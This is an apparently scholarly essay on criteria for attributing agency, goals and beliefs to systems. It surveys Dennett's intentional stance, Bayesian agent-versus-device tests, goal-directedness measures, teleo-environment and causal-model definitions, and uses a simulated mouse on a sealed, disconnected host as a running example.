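In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives a more precise account of what makes a pattern real. He shows six pictures of 900 dots each, made by a program that printed alternating black and white bars with different amounts of noise. Describing a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. A picture contains a real pattern if it has a shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". The noisiest picture no longer contains the pattern, because the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description.

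Dennett then turns to the Game of Life. Each cell has eight neighbours. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it will be off. Gliders and other small shapes can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. By one estimate, a version that can also copy itself would need about 10¹³ cells, which would fill a screen three kilometres across if each cell were a millimetre wide. Such a computer could run any chess program, so Dennett imagines it running a program that plays against itself.

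We could predict this world's future perfectly by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. If we knew which shapes stood for which chess moves, we could instead work out White's best move and predict the next stream of gliders from that. We would sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine. But the intentional stance lets us make the prediction with far less computation. The system therefore passes the test even though it has no contact with anything beyond its grid.

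In both texts, whether the stance succeeds is a fact about the system, regardless of who uses it. Dennett gives rival interpretations more weight in the later text. In 1981 he considers them important in theory but negligible in practice when the system is a person. In 1991 he describes two observers, Brown and Jones, who both predict a woman named Ella well over the long run but disagree about whether she will kill herself. Even if she does, Jones, who predicted she would not, can fairly count this as one of the occasional errors he had allowed for, and there may be no deeper fact about which observer was right about her beliefs.

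The texts also seem to differ about connections to the world, which are central to the thermostat example but hardly come up in the chess player example. The texts are consistent if we count the board and the opponent, which are both on the grid, as the player's surroundings. This is easy to accept for chess, because a chess position is the same whether the pieces are made of wood or of gliders. It would be harder to accept that a pattern on the grid had beliefs about Winnipeg.

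### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the stance into a calculation. They consider a system with known inputs x and outputs y, and compare two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. A *device* is a rule that goes directly from the inputs and outputs so far to the next output. An *agent* has a goal and usually takes the best action for achieving it, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, then by Bayes' theorem

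P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / [M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)]

M_g is the probability of the observed outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all candidate agents and weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. M_d is the same average over devices. The system is probably an agent if its behaviour would be less surprising from an agent than from a device.

The researchers tested this by steering a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible agents had four goals, one for each balloon. The possible devices responded only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, or more than 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the surprise under each explanation, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better:

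| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Followed the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
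| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

These verdicts are mostly the ones we would want. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1, and the clumsy route to the blue one does so even more strongly, because that balloon is so hard to reach by accident. The triangle that switched targets counts as an agent only if we allow agents to change goals. Otherwise, its surprise as an agent rises to 92.1, and the test classifies it as a device. The random path shows that the test has no option for "neither".

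Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and prior assumptions. Some of these assumptions are hard to choose well. If the devices include every possible computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, some of them will plan towards goals. Any agent can then be described as a device by adding a fixed-length description of the planner. Penalising slow programs reduces this problem, but it can make everything look like an agent. The researchers suggest penalising complicated goals more heavily to compensate, which seems ad hoc.

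The formula has no term for whether the host is online. If x and y are the mouse's own inputs and outputs, they are identical in the three runs, and so is the probability that the mouse is an agent. If we instead apply the formula to the host during the sealed run, there are no outputs to explain, so both families fit perfectly and the probability stays at its initial value of one half.

### Moving the cheese

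Suppose the cheese is usually on the right and a mouse that has settled down goes right ten times in a row. We compare one device, "goes right", with one agent, "seeks cheese", and allow each an average of one mistake in ten moves. The behaviour has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under either hypothesis, so the probability that the mouse is an agent remains one half however long we watch.

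Now we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, give the mouse time to adjust, and watch ten more moves. The learning mouse goes left each time. "Seeks cheese" again gives this a probability of 0.9¹⁰, but "goes right" gives it only 0.1¹⁰. The odds that the mouse is an agent are now 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The fixed mouse keeps going right, and the odds that it is a device are just as strong.

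The test is less decisive than this suggests, because "goes right" is a weak competing description. The learning mouse's code sends it to the side with the higher tally. That rule maps past inputs to the next output, so it counts as a device. It fits the behaviour as well as "seeks cheese" does and is about as simple. The same is true of a thermostat, which Orseau and colleagues consider a borderline case. "Start heating when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" describe it about equally well. By contrast, they consider the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, a strong candidate for agency even when it reacts to the board without searching ahead. Describing the network by listing its weights would take vastly longer than saying "it wants to win".

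Kenton and colleagues raise two problems with this approach. First, if a system has only a few possible actions, as the mouse does in a single round, there is nothing to compress, because "right" is already as short as any description of a goal. Second, the test uses only what a system actually does, so it may count objects that succeed by luck as agents. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. It stops the water optimally, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

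A simulated mouse may be a better example than the rock, since "stays where it is" is a good device description of the rock, as it was of the lectern. Suppose the mouse has learned its way through a large maze, and we copy its moves into a second program that only replays them. As long as the maze stays the same, the copy will look just as much like an agent as the original. Changing the maze would reveal the difference, but nobody can do that on a sealed host. We can instead run the same program on a connected host and change the maze there to learn what the sealed program would have done.

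### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how far a system pursues a given goal, rather than whether it is an agent. They use a causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others. For each level of success at the goal, they take the most random policy that achieves it. They then measure how much better the best-fitting of these policies predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing does.

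In their own example, a mouse can see some cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best policy predicts its moves with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. It also scores 0.69 if it always goes away from the cheese, because consistently avoiding it is unlikely to be an accident.

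MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't affect. On ice so slippery that p is 0.5, the mouse in our example therefore scores zero for cheese, whatever it does. On ordinary ice, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69, whether or not the host is connected. If the operator's screen flashes whenever the mouse gets the cheese, then in the connected run the mouse also scores 0.69 for making the screen flash. In the sealed run it can't affect the screen, so that score drops to zero. Sealing the host can therefore remove goals we might have attributed to the mouse, but only ones that concern the outside world.

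A patient who can't move at all would score zero for every goal outside her own head. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a related point about a grid with no cheese, where looking for cheese can't be distinguished from wandering at random. The patient's score of zero is better read as a lack of behavioural evidence than as proof that she doesn't have the goal.

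Rajcic and Søgaard also ask what it means for the mouse to want cheese. Does it want this piece or any piece? Would it still go for cheese it couldn't eat until later, or for cream cheese? They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of this. We have to decide whether to test for "cheese" or "cheese now", but once we have, the mouse's behaviour determines how well the description fits. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) similarly treats the stance as optional and suggests that most systems can be interpreted as agents in many ways.

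Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to take the idea beyond toy examples. They compared how likely a policy is to result from pursuing a randomly chosen goal well with how likely it is to result from choosing a policy at random. They trained classifiers to estimate ratios of this kind in small decision problems, then tried an analogous method on the language model Llama-2-7B. A classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish versions trained on feedback about one token (a word or piece of a word) per text from versions trained on feedback about every token. The classifier also worked on a different set of maths problems. This is decent evidence that the training leaves a detectable trace, but it falls well short of showing that one version is more goal-directed than the other.

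### Looking for agents without knowing where they are

In all these tests, someone has already pointed at the mouse. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life, in which nobody has said what the agents are. The method takes any structure, meaning a particular arrangement of states on some finite set of cells at a given time, and asks which utility function u it has. A utility function here assigns a number to each possible history of the whole world. Bayes' theorem gives

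P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen to put that structure there. P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. In effect, the formula equates "this structure has the goal u" with "something with the goal u chose this structure".

A structure's effect is weak evidence of a goal if many other structures would have the same effect. Suppose 1,000 different structures could occupy a patch of cells, and 500 of them would increase disorder equally well. Someone who wanted disorder would have a 1 in 500 chance of picking any particular one of those. If just two of the structures would produce a steady stream of gliders, someone who wanted gliders would pick each with probability 1/2. If a structure does both, and the two goals were equally plausible beforehand, the odds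 are 250 to 1 that the goal was gliders rather than disorder.

Oesterheld doesn't draw a line between agents and everything else. Structures with no apparent purpose mostly get a utility function that is indifferent between all outcomes. The ethical aim is to add up the welfare of everything in the world that has preferences, without needing a list of those things in advance. The method doesn't need anyone outside to interact with the grid, so it would give the same results for a sealed world.

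The calculation sums over every possible structure and utility function, and Oesterheld acknowledges that it is incomputable. It also requires a settled account of rational choice, which philosophers don't have, and trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. The rock in the pipe is a worse problem here than it was for Orseau and colleagues, because someone who wanted to stop the water might well choose that rock.

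### A pattern that nobody sees

One might object that the intentional stance is a tool for making predictions, and nobody can use a pattern they can't observe to predict anything. Dennett gives this objection some support. He describes a pattern as "by definition" a candidate for recognition, and thinks we should take seriously the apparent contradiction in "indiscernible pattern". He also illustrates the reality of patterns with people who get rich by betting on them, but nobody could collect on a bet about the sealed mouse.

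However, the same paper holds that a pattern is real if a shorter description of the data exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The noisiest picture of bars lacks a pattern because of how its dots are arranged, but a clear picture in a dark room still has one. The sealed run goes through the same states as the read-out run, so the same short description fits both. Erasing the record afterwards doesn't change which states the run went through, so the description still fits.

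It also matters whether usefulness is what makes something an agent or only a sign that it is one. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers the objection that treating AI systems as agents is just a useful heuristic, and replies that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness is at least good evidence that they really are agents. If usefulness is only a sign, sealing the host deprives us of evidence but doesn't change whether the computation is an agent.

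The objection could still succeed if something counted as an agent only when some actual person would find it useful to treat it as one. Even then, it wouldn't rule out agents in every sealed simulation. Dennett argues that beings who observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves. A sealed world of simulated traders who predicted each other's bids would contain its own observers, and the stance would be useful to them. The mouse has no such observers, so this view would deny that it is an agent in the sealed run. The view would also have to deny that a real mouse is an agent if it lives on an island that nobody ever visits, which seems a good reason to reject the view.

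### Brains in vats

Putnam imagined a brain that has always been in a vat, where a computer feeds it experiences. He argued that a word can refer to something only if the speaker has the right kind of causal connection with it. If an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill, it hasn't depicted him, because it has never had anything to do with him. Similarly, when the brain thinks "there is a tree", it isn't thinking about trees, but at most about whatever in the computer produces its experiences of trees. Putnam concluded that we can know we are not brains of this sort, since such a brain couldn't think that it was in a vat.

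*Content externalism* is the general view that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. Dennett discusses another of Putnam's examples, Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the stuff people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone instantly swapped you with your double there, neither of you would notice. But your beliefs about your boiler are about the one in your own cellar, not its twin, and nothing inside your head determines that.

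Isolation can therefore change what a simulated agent is thinking about. Suppose a simulated householder turns up the heating in response to live temperature readings from Winnipeg. If we replace the readings with random numbers that happen to be identical, the householder will behave exactly the same way, but an externalist will say it is no longer responding to Winnipeg. If we instead cut off the readings halfway through, its memories of last week's cold spell are presumably still about Winnipeg, so past connections may matter too. The history before a run can matter in the same way, even though it doesn't count against causal isolation.

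Hardly anything changes for the mouse, because it hasn't encountered real cheese in any of the three runs. If its internal states are about anything, they are about simulated cheese, and its connection to the simulated cheese is the same in all three.

None of this shows that a sealed agent isn't an agent. That would also require the claim that if its thoughts aren't about our world, they aren't about anything. Putnam's argument doesn't imply this, because the brain's thoughts could still be about parts of the computer. The claim is more plausible for something cut off from its own surroundings. A thermostat's control unit left in a drawer has internal states, but there is no boiler for them to be about and no behaviour to predict.

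Some philosophers object that if Putnam were right, we couldn't know what our own words mean. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* argues that a causal theory of reference doesn't have this consequence in general, but that Putnam's argument for the theory does. Even if the simulated householder didn't know whether its thoughts were about Winnipeg or a list of random numbers, it would still turn up the heating when the reading fell.

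## Testing from inputs and outputs alone

Dennett's test depends on how well the intentional stance predicts a system. We can also ask which goals and beliefs a system's behaviour is consistent with. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) answer this mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, using only the system's inputs and outputs. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. The theory covers systems that behave as if they were agents, and leaves open whether a "true" agent needs something more.

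### The mouse as a transducer

A *transducer* has a finite list of possible inputs and a finite list of possible outputs. At each step it produces an output, perhaps at random, and receives an input. It then becomes another transducer, which can depend on that output and input. This amounts to specifying how likely each sequence of outputs is for every sequence of inputs, on the condition that no output depends on later inputs.

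The mouse's outputs are "left" and "right", and its inputs are "cheese" and "no cheese". The fixed mouse goes right and stays the same whether or not it gets the cheese. When the learning mouse goes right and gets the cheese, it adds one point to its right-hand tally, so it may behave differently later.

A transducer leaves out the mechanism. A mouse that compares two tallies and a mouse that looks up each move in an enormous table are the same transducer if they would always respond the same way. But a transducer also includes responses to inputs the system never received, so a program that only replays a mouse's moves through a maze is a different transducer from the mouse it copies.

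### An imagined environment

To attribute goals and beliefs to a system, McGregor, timorl and Virgo imagine an environment for it, which they call a *teleo-environment*. This is a transducer facing the other way. It takes the system's actions as its inputs, and it outputs the system's observations together with a signal for "success" or "no success". The system can't see the signal. If S(π, ε) is the probability that policy π succeeds at least once in teleo-environment ε, then π is optimal for ε when

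S(π, ε) ≥ S(π′, ε) for every policy π′

A policy is uniquely optimal for ε when every other policy does strictly worse. If a system's policy is optimal for ε, we can consistently treat the system as believing that it lives in ε and wanting to succeed there.

To fit the mouse into this scheme, we can define success as having the cheese when a bell rings. The bell rings once, after a randomly chosen round, and the mouse can't hear it. With the usual ice and cheese, always going right succeeds with probability 0.7, and any policy that might ever go left does worse. The fixed mouse is therefore uniquely optimal, so we may say that it wants cheese and believes that the cheese is usually on the right. If success just meant getting the cheese at some point, even a mouse that always went left would almost certainly succeed eventually, so "always left" and "always right" would both be optimal.

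Many other descriptions also fit the computation's behaviour. It might want to be in the right-hand square and be indifferent to cheese. Or it might hate cheese and believe that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, so that going right usually avoids it. Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour treat the environment as known. Here, the goal and the beliefs have to be inferred together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

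None of these packages has to match the mouse's actual surroundings. McGregor and colleagues leave out the true environment, unlike most work on the free energy principle, which ties a system's beliefs to its actual environment. If we moved the cheese permanently to the left, the fixed mouse would still be optimal for a world with the cheese on the right.

### Keeping the beliefs up to date

An attribution that fits at the start of a run should still make sense later. McGregor and colleagues show that it does, provided we update it. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then what remains of the policy after any possible series of actions and observations is optimal for what remains of the teleo-environment. The update applies Bayes' rule to what the system did and observed, but it also assumes that success hasn't happened yet, even if it has.

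They illustrate the twist with a system that has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step and moving to environment X. Otherwise it fails and moves to environment Y. The system can't tell which environment it is in, and succeeding requires action A in X but action B in Y. It should choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y, because only its first success counts and a success in X would be its second. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning seems to favour A, because it makes X far more likely. We can get ordinary Bayesian updating back by rewriting the imagined environment so that it never gives a second success.

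In the sealed run, we can therefore carry an attribution forward from round to round using only the mouse's moves and observations, which are all inside the host.

### Every deterministic system qualifies

The main theorem is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that its past inputs and outputs always determine what it does next.

One half of the proof rules out random policies. A mouse that tosses a coin in each round is a mixture of other mice, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average can't be higher than all the values in it, so at least one of those mice does at least as well, and the coin-tossing mouse isn't uniquely optimal.

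For the other half, we can construct an environment for any deterministic policy. The environment sends random observations and gives the system a 50% chance of success at each step, as long as the system follows the policy exactly. After the first departure, success is permanently impossible, a condition *Formalising the intentional stance 2* calls "doom". A system that follows the policy is practically certain to succeed eventually. Any other system does worse because it has some chance of departing from the policy before its first success.

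McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means we can't recognise agents just by watching for some distinctive behaviour. For example, a thermostat stuck on "off" is deterministic, so it is uniquely optimal for an imagined world in which switching on would make success impossible. Random systems can be given attributions too, though not unique ones, because every policy is optimal in a world where success never comes.

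The theorem challenges tests like the one by Orseau and colleagues, which distinguished balloon-seeking triangles from wall-following ones. That test allowed four goals, and none of them was "follow the walls or be doomed". Any useful test seems to need some restriction of this kind, but the choice of which goals to allow needs a defence.

Determinism also depends on where we draw the boundary. Suppose a random number generator makes a mouse go right nine times out of ten. If we put the generator inside the boundary and fix its seed, the mouse is deterministic and some teleo-environment singles it out. If we treat the same numbers as unpredictable noise, no teleo-environment does. Unplugging the network cable changes neither the generator nor how we describe it.

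### Cutting at the mouse and cutting at the host

If we draw the boundary at the mouse's own senses and moves, sealing the host changes nothing. The same code gives the same response to every possible series of "cheese" and "no cheese", so the transducer is the same in all three runs and is optimal for the same teleo-environments. The operator of the connected run can produce series of inputs that would otherwise be unlikely, but the transducer already includes the mouse's response to them.

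If we instead draw the boundary around the host, nothing comes in during the sealed run and the output is always blank. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* notes that when only one output is possible, there is only one policy, and it is uniquely optimal for every teleo-environment. The host is therefore uniquely optimal whether the goal is to get cheese, to get no cheese or to be switched off. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues would score the host at zero for every goal about the world outside it. Both results arise because the host has no alternatives, so we can't infer anything about its goals from its behaviour.

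The result can depend on which outputs we count as possible. Suppose the host has a working network port that its program never uses. If we count "send a message" as a possible output, silence becomes one policy among many, and we can describe the host as needing to stay silent to avoid doom. In this framework, a host that can't send anything is therefore a different system from one that can but doesn't, even though both are silent.

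In the read-out run, the host eventually prints a number, say 702. Because it could have printed a different number, this output rules out some attributions, such as that the host wants above all to print 703. The connected host responds to clicks with pictures, which rules out many more. Sealing the host gradually removes any reason to prefer one attribution to another, but only for attributions made to the host itself.

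### Reading beliefs off internal states

The mouse with two tallies and the mouse with a lookup table may deserve different descriptions, and we can only tell them apart by looking inside. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, start from a machine with internal states, inputs and a rule for moving between states. An interpretation assigns a belief to each state, in the form of probabilities for something the machine can't observe directly. It also includes a model of how that hidden thing produces the inputs. If the hidden thing doesn't change, the interpretation is consistent when, for every possible move from state y to state y′ on input s,

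ψ(h | y) × φ(s | h) = P(s | y) × ψ(h | y′)

Here ψ(h | y) is the probability that the machine in state y assigns to hypothesis h, φ(s | h) is the probability of input s if h is true, and P(s | y) is the probability that the machine in state y assigns to input s. The equation is Bayes' rule, with the machine's next state representing its updated belief.

One of their examples is a machine that stores a single number k, which goes up by 1 on one kind of input and down by 1 on the other. A mouse that saw where the cheese had been after each round could keep such a number, adding 1 for the right and subtracting 1 for the left. We can read k as a belief about which side the cheese favours. If the mouse's model is that the favoured side gets the cheese 75% of the time, as in the paper's example, each sighting on the right triples the odds in favour of the right. If its model says 90%, each sighting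 multiplies them by nine:

| k | Belief that the cheese favours the right, with a 75% model | With a 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| 3 | 0.964 | 0.999 |

Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine favours either one. The 75% model is wrong about the simulated world, where the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, but this doesn't count against it. A reasoner can be consistent but mistaken, so Virgo and colleagues make the test depend only on the machine's internal workings. They leave open whether wider facts, such as what the designer intended, could settle which reading is correct, but sealing the host wouldn't change those facts either.

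The test allows every machine a trivial interpretation, in which its beliefs never change. It rules out any other interpretation for a machine with finitely many states that can jump from any state to any other on any input, because all the states it might jump to would have to stand for the same updated belief. Taken literally, the test is much too strict. A real computer's memory has some minuscule chance of being scrambled into any state, which would leave the computer with only the trivial interpretation. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition exists for approximate reasoning, which is what real hardware would need.

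The test is lenient in another respect. If a machine is certain that an input won't come and it comes anyway, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the machine should believe afterwards, so the test allows any belief.

We can also apply this test to the host in the sealed run. With only one possible input, the input carries no information, so the equation reduces to ψ(h | y′) = ψ(h | y) and the host can't learn about anything fixed. But Virgo and colleagues also allow hidden things that change over time, and beliefs about those can change without any evidence. A prisoner in a dark cell can keep count of the days, and we could interpret a sealed host with a working clock as doing the same. So under this test, unlike the one based on inputs and outputs, we could still interpret the sealed host as having beliefs that change.

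*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) adds goals and actions. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which someone acts, collects rewards and gets only indirect evidence about the state of the world. A machine counts as solving one if its states stand for properly updated beliefs and its output is always the best action given those beliefs. Biehl and Virgo propose using the word "agent" for a machine together with a POMDP it counts as solving.

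Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist with an example whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which we read as the probability that a hidden variable is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0 and input 1 arrives. The machine's rule then changes the number to 0.25. This is the correct belief under the attributed model, in which the variable was equally likely to end up as 1 or 2, and input 1 was three times as likely if it ended up as 2. The machine gives output 1 when its number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, a rule they take from a published solution to the problem.

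Their notion of belief doesn't require the actions to be real. A machine with no outputs can be consistently interpreted as having states that influence a hidden world, though the "actions" then exist only in the interpretation, much like running away in a dream. A sealed host could therefore qualify as a reasoner that believes it is acting. To qualify as solving a POMDP, it would also need to output the best actions available, but a system with only one possible output does this whatever the goal.

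### The world from the agent's side

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, ask how much of the world a simulation must contain to test an AI system before release. Testing a simple robot doesn't require simulating the planet's quantum physics. The simulation only has to reproduce the *interface*, which gives the probability of every series of outcomes that could reach the agent, for every series of actions it could take. A *world model* is any hidden process that produces those probabilities.

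Very different world models can have the same interface. As far as the mouse can tell, going right brings cheese with probability 0.7 and going left brings it with probability 0.3, independently in each round. The ice and the cheese produce these probabilities, but so would firmer ice, on which the mouse keeps its footing with probability 0.9, combined with cheese that is on the right 75% of the time. A program with no squares, ice or cheese could also produce them by tossing a weighted coin and reporting "cheese" or "no cheese". If the mouse only ever receives these reports, it can't tell the three worlds apart, however clever it is.

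Rosas and colleagues use this freedom to reduce the computing resources that simulations need. A world model that stores the full history always works, but it is enormous. We can shrink it by merging histories if every future series of actions would have the same results after each of them. This gives the smallest model whose state depends only on what has already happened. For the mouse's world, this model has a single state, because earlier rounds don't affect later ones. Allowing negative "probabilities" sometimes makes a model even smaller, but then nobody can simulate its hidden states step by step or make much sense of them.

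A connected run in which the operator never intervenes has the same interface as a sealed run, so the mouse can't tell which one it is in. If the operator sometimes moves the cheese, the interface changes, and a mouse with a good memory might notice the difference. It still couldn't tell whether an operator was moving the cheese or it was in a simulated world where the cheese moves by itself. All this requires the probabilities to match exactly. An agent might well detect a simulation that only approximates the world it imitates.

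Rosas and colleagues call an agent "contemplative" or passive when its actions make no difference to what it observes. The world model then reduces to a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and produces observations, with no role for actions. The mouse is in this position when the ice is so slippery that p is 0.5, though it can still observe and remember.

Two of the tests disagree here because only one depends on the actual world. If the mouse keeps going right on this ice, it scores zero for cheese on the measure by MacDermott and colleagues. According to McGregor and colleagues, we may still treat it as wanting cheese, because going right would be optimal in an imagined world where it helps. For a mouse that has lost all influence over its surroundings, "it is trying and failing" seems a better description than "it has no such goal", at least if it behaved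 the same way when the ice was better.

A system that is passive in this sense can still affect its surroundings. If each of the mouse's moves lit a lamp in the operator's office and the operator never responded, the mouse's observations would be the same whatever it did. It would therefore count as passive, even though its moves affected the office.

### Too many attributions

The approach's main weakness is that it doesn't rank attributions. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no counterpart to Dennett's criterion of usefulness, and that it permits "it must do exactly what it does, or be doomed" as well as any sensible account of what a system wants. They doubt that the first kind of account would ever help explain a real agent.

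They suspect that the answer lies in *bounded rationality*, the study of how to act well with limited memory or computing power. We would then compare a policy only with others that are possible under the same limits, which can change which policies are uniquely optimal. For example, suppose a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. Always turning off and never turning off both fail. If the driver turns off at each exit with probability x, the chance of success is x(1 − x), which peaks at one in four when x = 0.5. Tossing a coin is therefore uniquely optimal for a driver with no memory, although no random policy is uniquely optimal among all policies. Similarly, the learning mouse might be the best possible mouse that can store only two tallies, even if an ideal reasoner would do better.

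That would give us better attributions to choose from, but it wouldn't remove the bad ones. A policy that beats every rival also beats every rival on a shorter list, so the doom story still singles out every deterministic policy, whatever the limits. Ranking the attributions requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple imagined worlds. The doom story would usually do badly by that standard, because its imagined world has to contain a list of what the system would do in every situation. But for the fixed mouse, that list is just "go right", which is simpler than any story about cheese.

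## Testing whether behaviour adapts to changed consequences

The doom story fits the fixed mouse so well partly because the cheese has stayed in the same place. Moving it would distinguish the fixed mouse from the learning mouse, and Kenton and colleagues base their definition of agency on this kind of difference. They define an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a profit-maximising firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had started to care more about price.

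The definition is about what a system would do, so it isn't obvious how it applies to a sealed run, where nobody can change anything.

### Variables and their mechanisms

A *structural causal model* is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and some unobserved noise. An arrow from A to B means that B's equation depends on A. We *intervene* on a variable by replacing its equation with a value we choose and leaving the other equations unchanged. If we push the needle of a barometer to "stormy", the weather stays the same, so there is no arrow from the needle to the weather.

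The mouse's choice affects its position, which affects its score. For each of these three ordinary variables, Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* that sets how the ordinary variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for position is p, the chance that the mouse keeps its footing. The mechanism for score is q, the chance that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism for choice is the mouse's policy.

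Scientists often assume that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but temperature depends on altitude in the same way in all of them. Policies are an exception. The learning mouse's policy depends on p and q, so the full diagram has arrows from the ice and the cheese odds to the policy. These arrows represent the mouse's response to what happened in earlier rounds. They seem to run backwards in time only because, in each round, the mouse moves before it finds out whether it gets any cheese.

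The experimenter therefore has to change a mechanism in every round and give the mouse time to learn. If the cheese moves in only a single round, after the mouse has settled, the mouse has no chance to adapt, so we can't learn from the result whether it is an agent. Measuring the policy also takes many rounds (strictly, infinitely many).

### From experiments to agents

The first algorithm starts by finding the diagram's arrows, each of which means that one variable directly influences another. To test for an arrow, the experimenter holds all the other variables fixed, varies the first, and checks whether the second behaves differently. Repeating this for every pair of variables, and for every combination of values of the rest, gives the whole diagram. The method works even when mechanisms influence each other in a circle, as the policies of two competing firms might. The algorithm rejects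 the model if any variable doesn't have exactly one mechanism, or if there is an arrow the model doesn't allow.

It then labels some of the arrows between mechanisms as *terminal*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal under two conditions:

1. V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it directly affects. This suggests that W matters for its own sake, and not just for what it leads to.
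2. V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism once the experimenter has cut V off from everything it directly affects. This suggests that V was responding because of what it could bring about.

The first condition needs to hold for only one way of making the cut, but the second must hold for every way. The cuts must also last long enough for an agent to find out about them.

The second algorithm uses the arrows to label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from W's mechanism to V's, V is a decision and W is a utility, something an agent is trying to increase. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent, and every other variable is a chance variable. A row of falling dominoes has no arrows between its mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no agents in it.

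We can run this on the learning mouse, assuming that it goes right whenever neither side is clearly better:

| What the experimenter sets | Chance of scoring after "right" | Chance of scoring after "left" | Mouse settles on |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.75, q = 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| p = 0.75, q = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| p = 0.25, q = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Mouse always lands on the right, q = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Right |
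| Mouse always lands on the right, q = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Right |
| Coin toss decides the score, p = 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |
| Coin toss decides the score, p = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Right |

The mouse reverses its choice when the cheese goes from being mostly on the right to mostly on the left, so there is an arrow from the cheese odds to the policy. The score doesn't affect anything else in the model, so it has no effects to cut and the first condition holds. If the mouse ends up on the right whatever it chooses, moving the cheese no longer changes its policy. The second condition therefore also holds, and the arrow is terminal.

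Changing the ice also reverses the mouse's choice, but not when a coin decides the score. The mouse cares where it ends up only because of the cheese, so the arrow from the ice to the choice isn't terminal. The algorithms therefore classify the choice as a decision, the score as a utility and the position as chance. The fixed mouse would go right in every row, so the algorithms wouldn't find an agent.

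### Disconnection as a diagnostic

To pass the test, a decision must respond to a change when its effects are in place and stop responding when the experimenter removes them. Suppose the programmer adds a signpost that always points to the side where the cheese is more likely to be. The signpost responds to the cheese odds, but it fails the second condition because it would respond even if nothing ever looked at it. If the mouse stops adapting once its decision no longer affects its position, that is part of the evidence that it was an agent.

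When a mouse lives on ice where p is 0.5, its choice never matters. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives it a score of zero for goal-directedness towards cheese. The algorithms still find a decision if the model allows the ice to be less slippery, because the experimenter also tries settings other than the current one.

If a model doesn't allow behaviour to adapt, it contains no decision. In an essay on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he might have some in a model that included walking around his garden. They also don't use "agent" for a completely paralysed person who has no way to choose an action.

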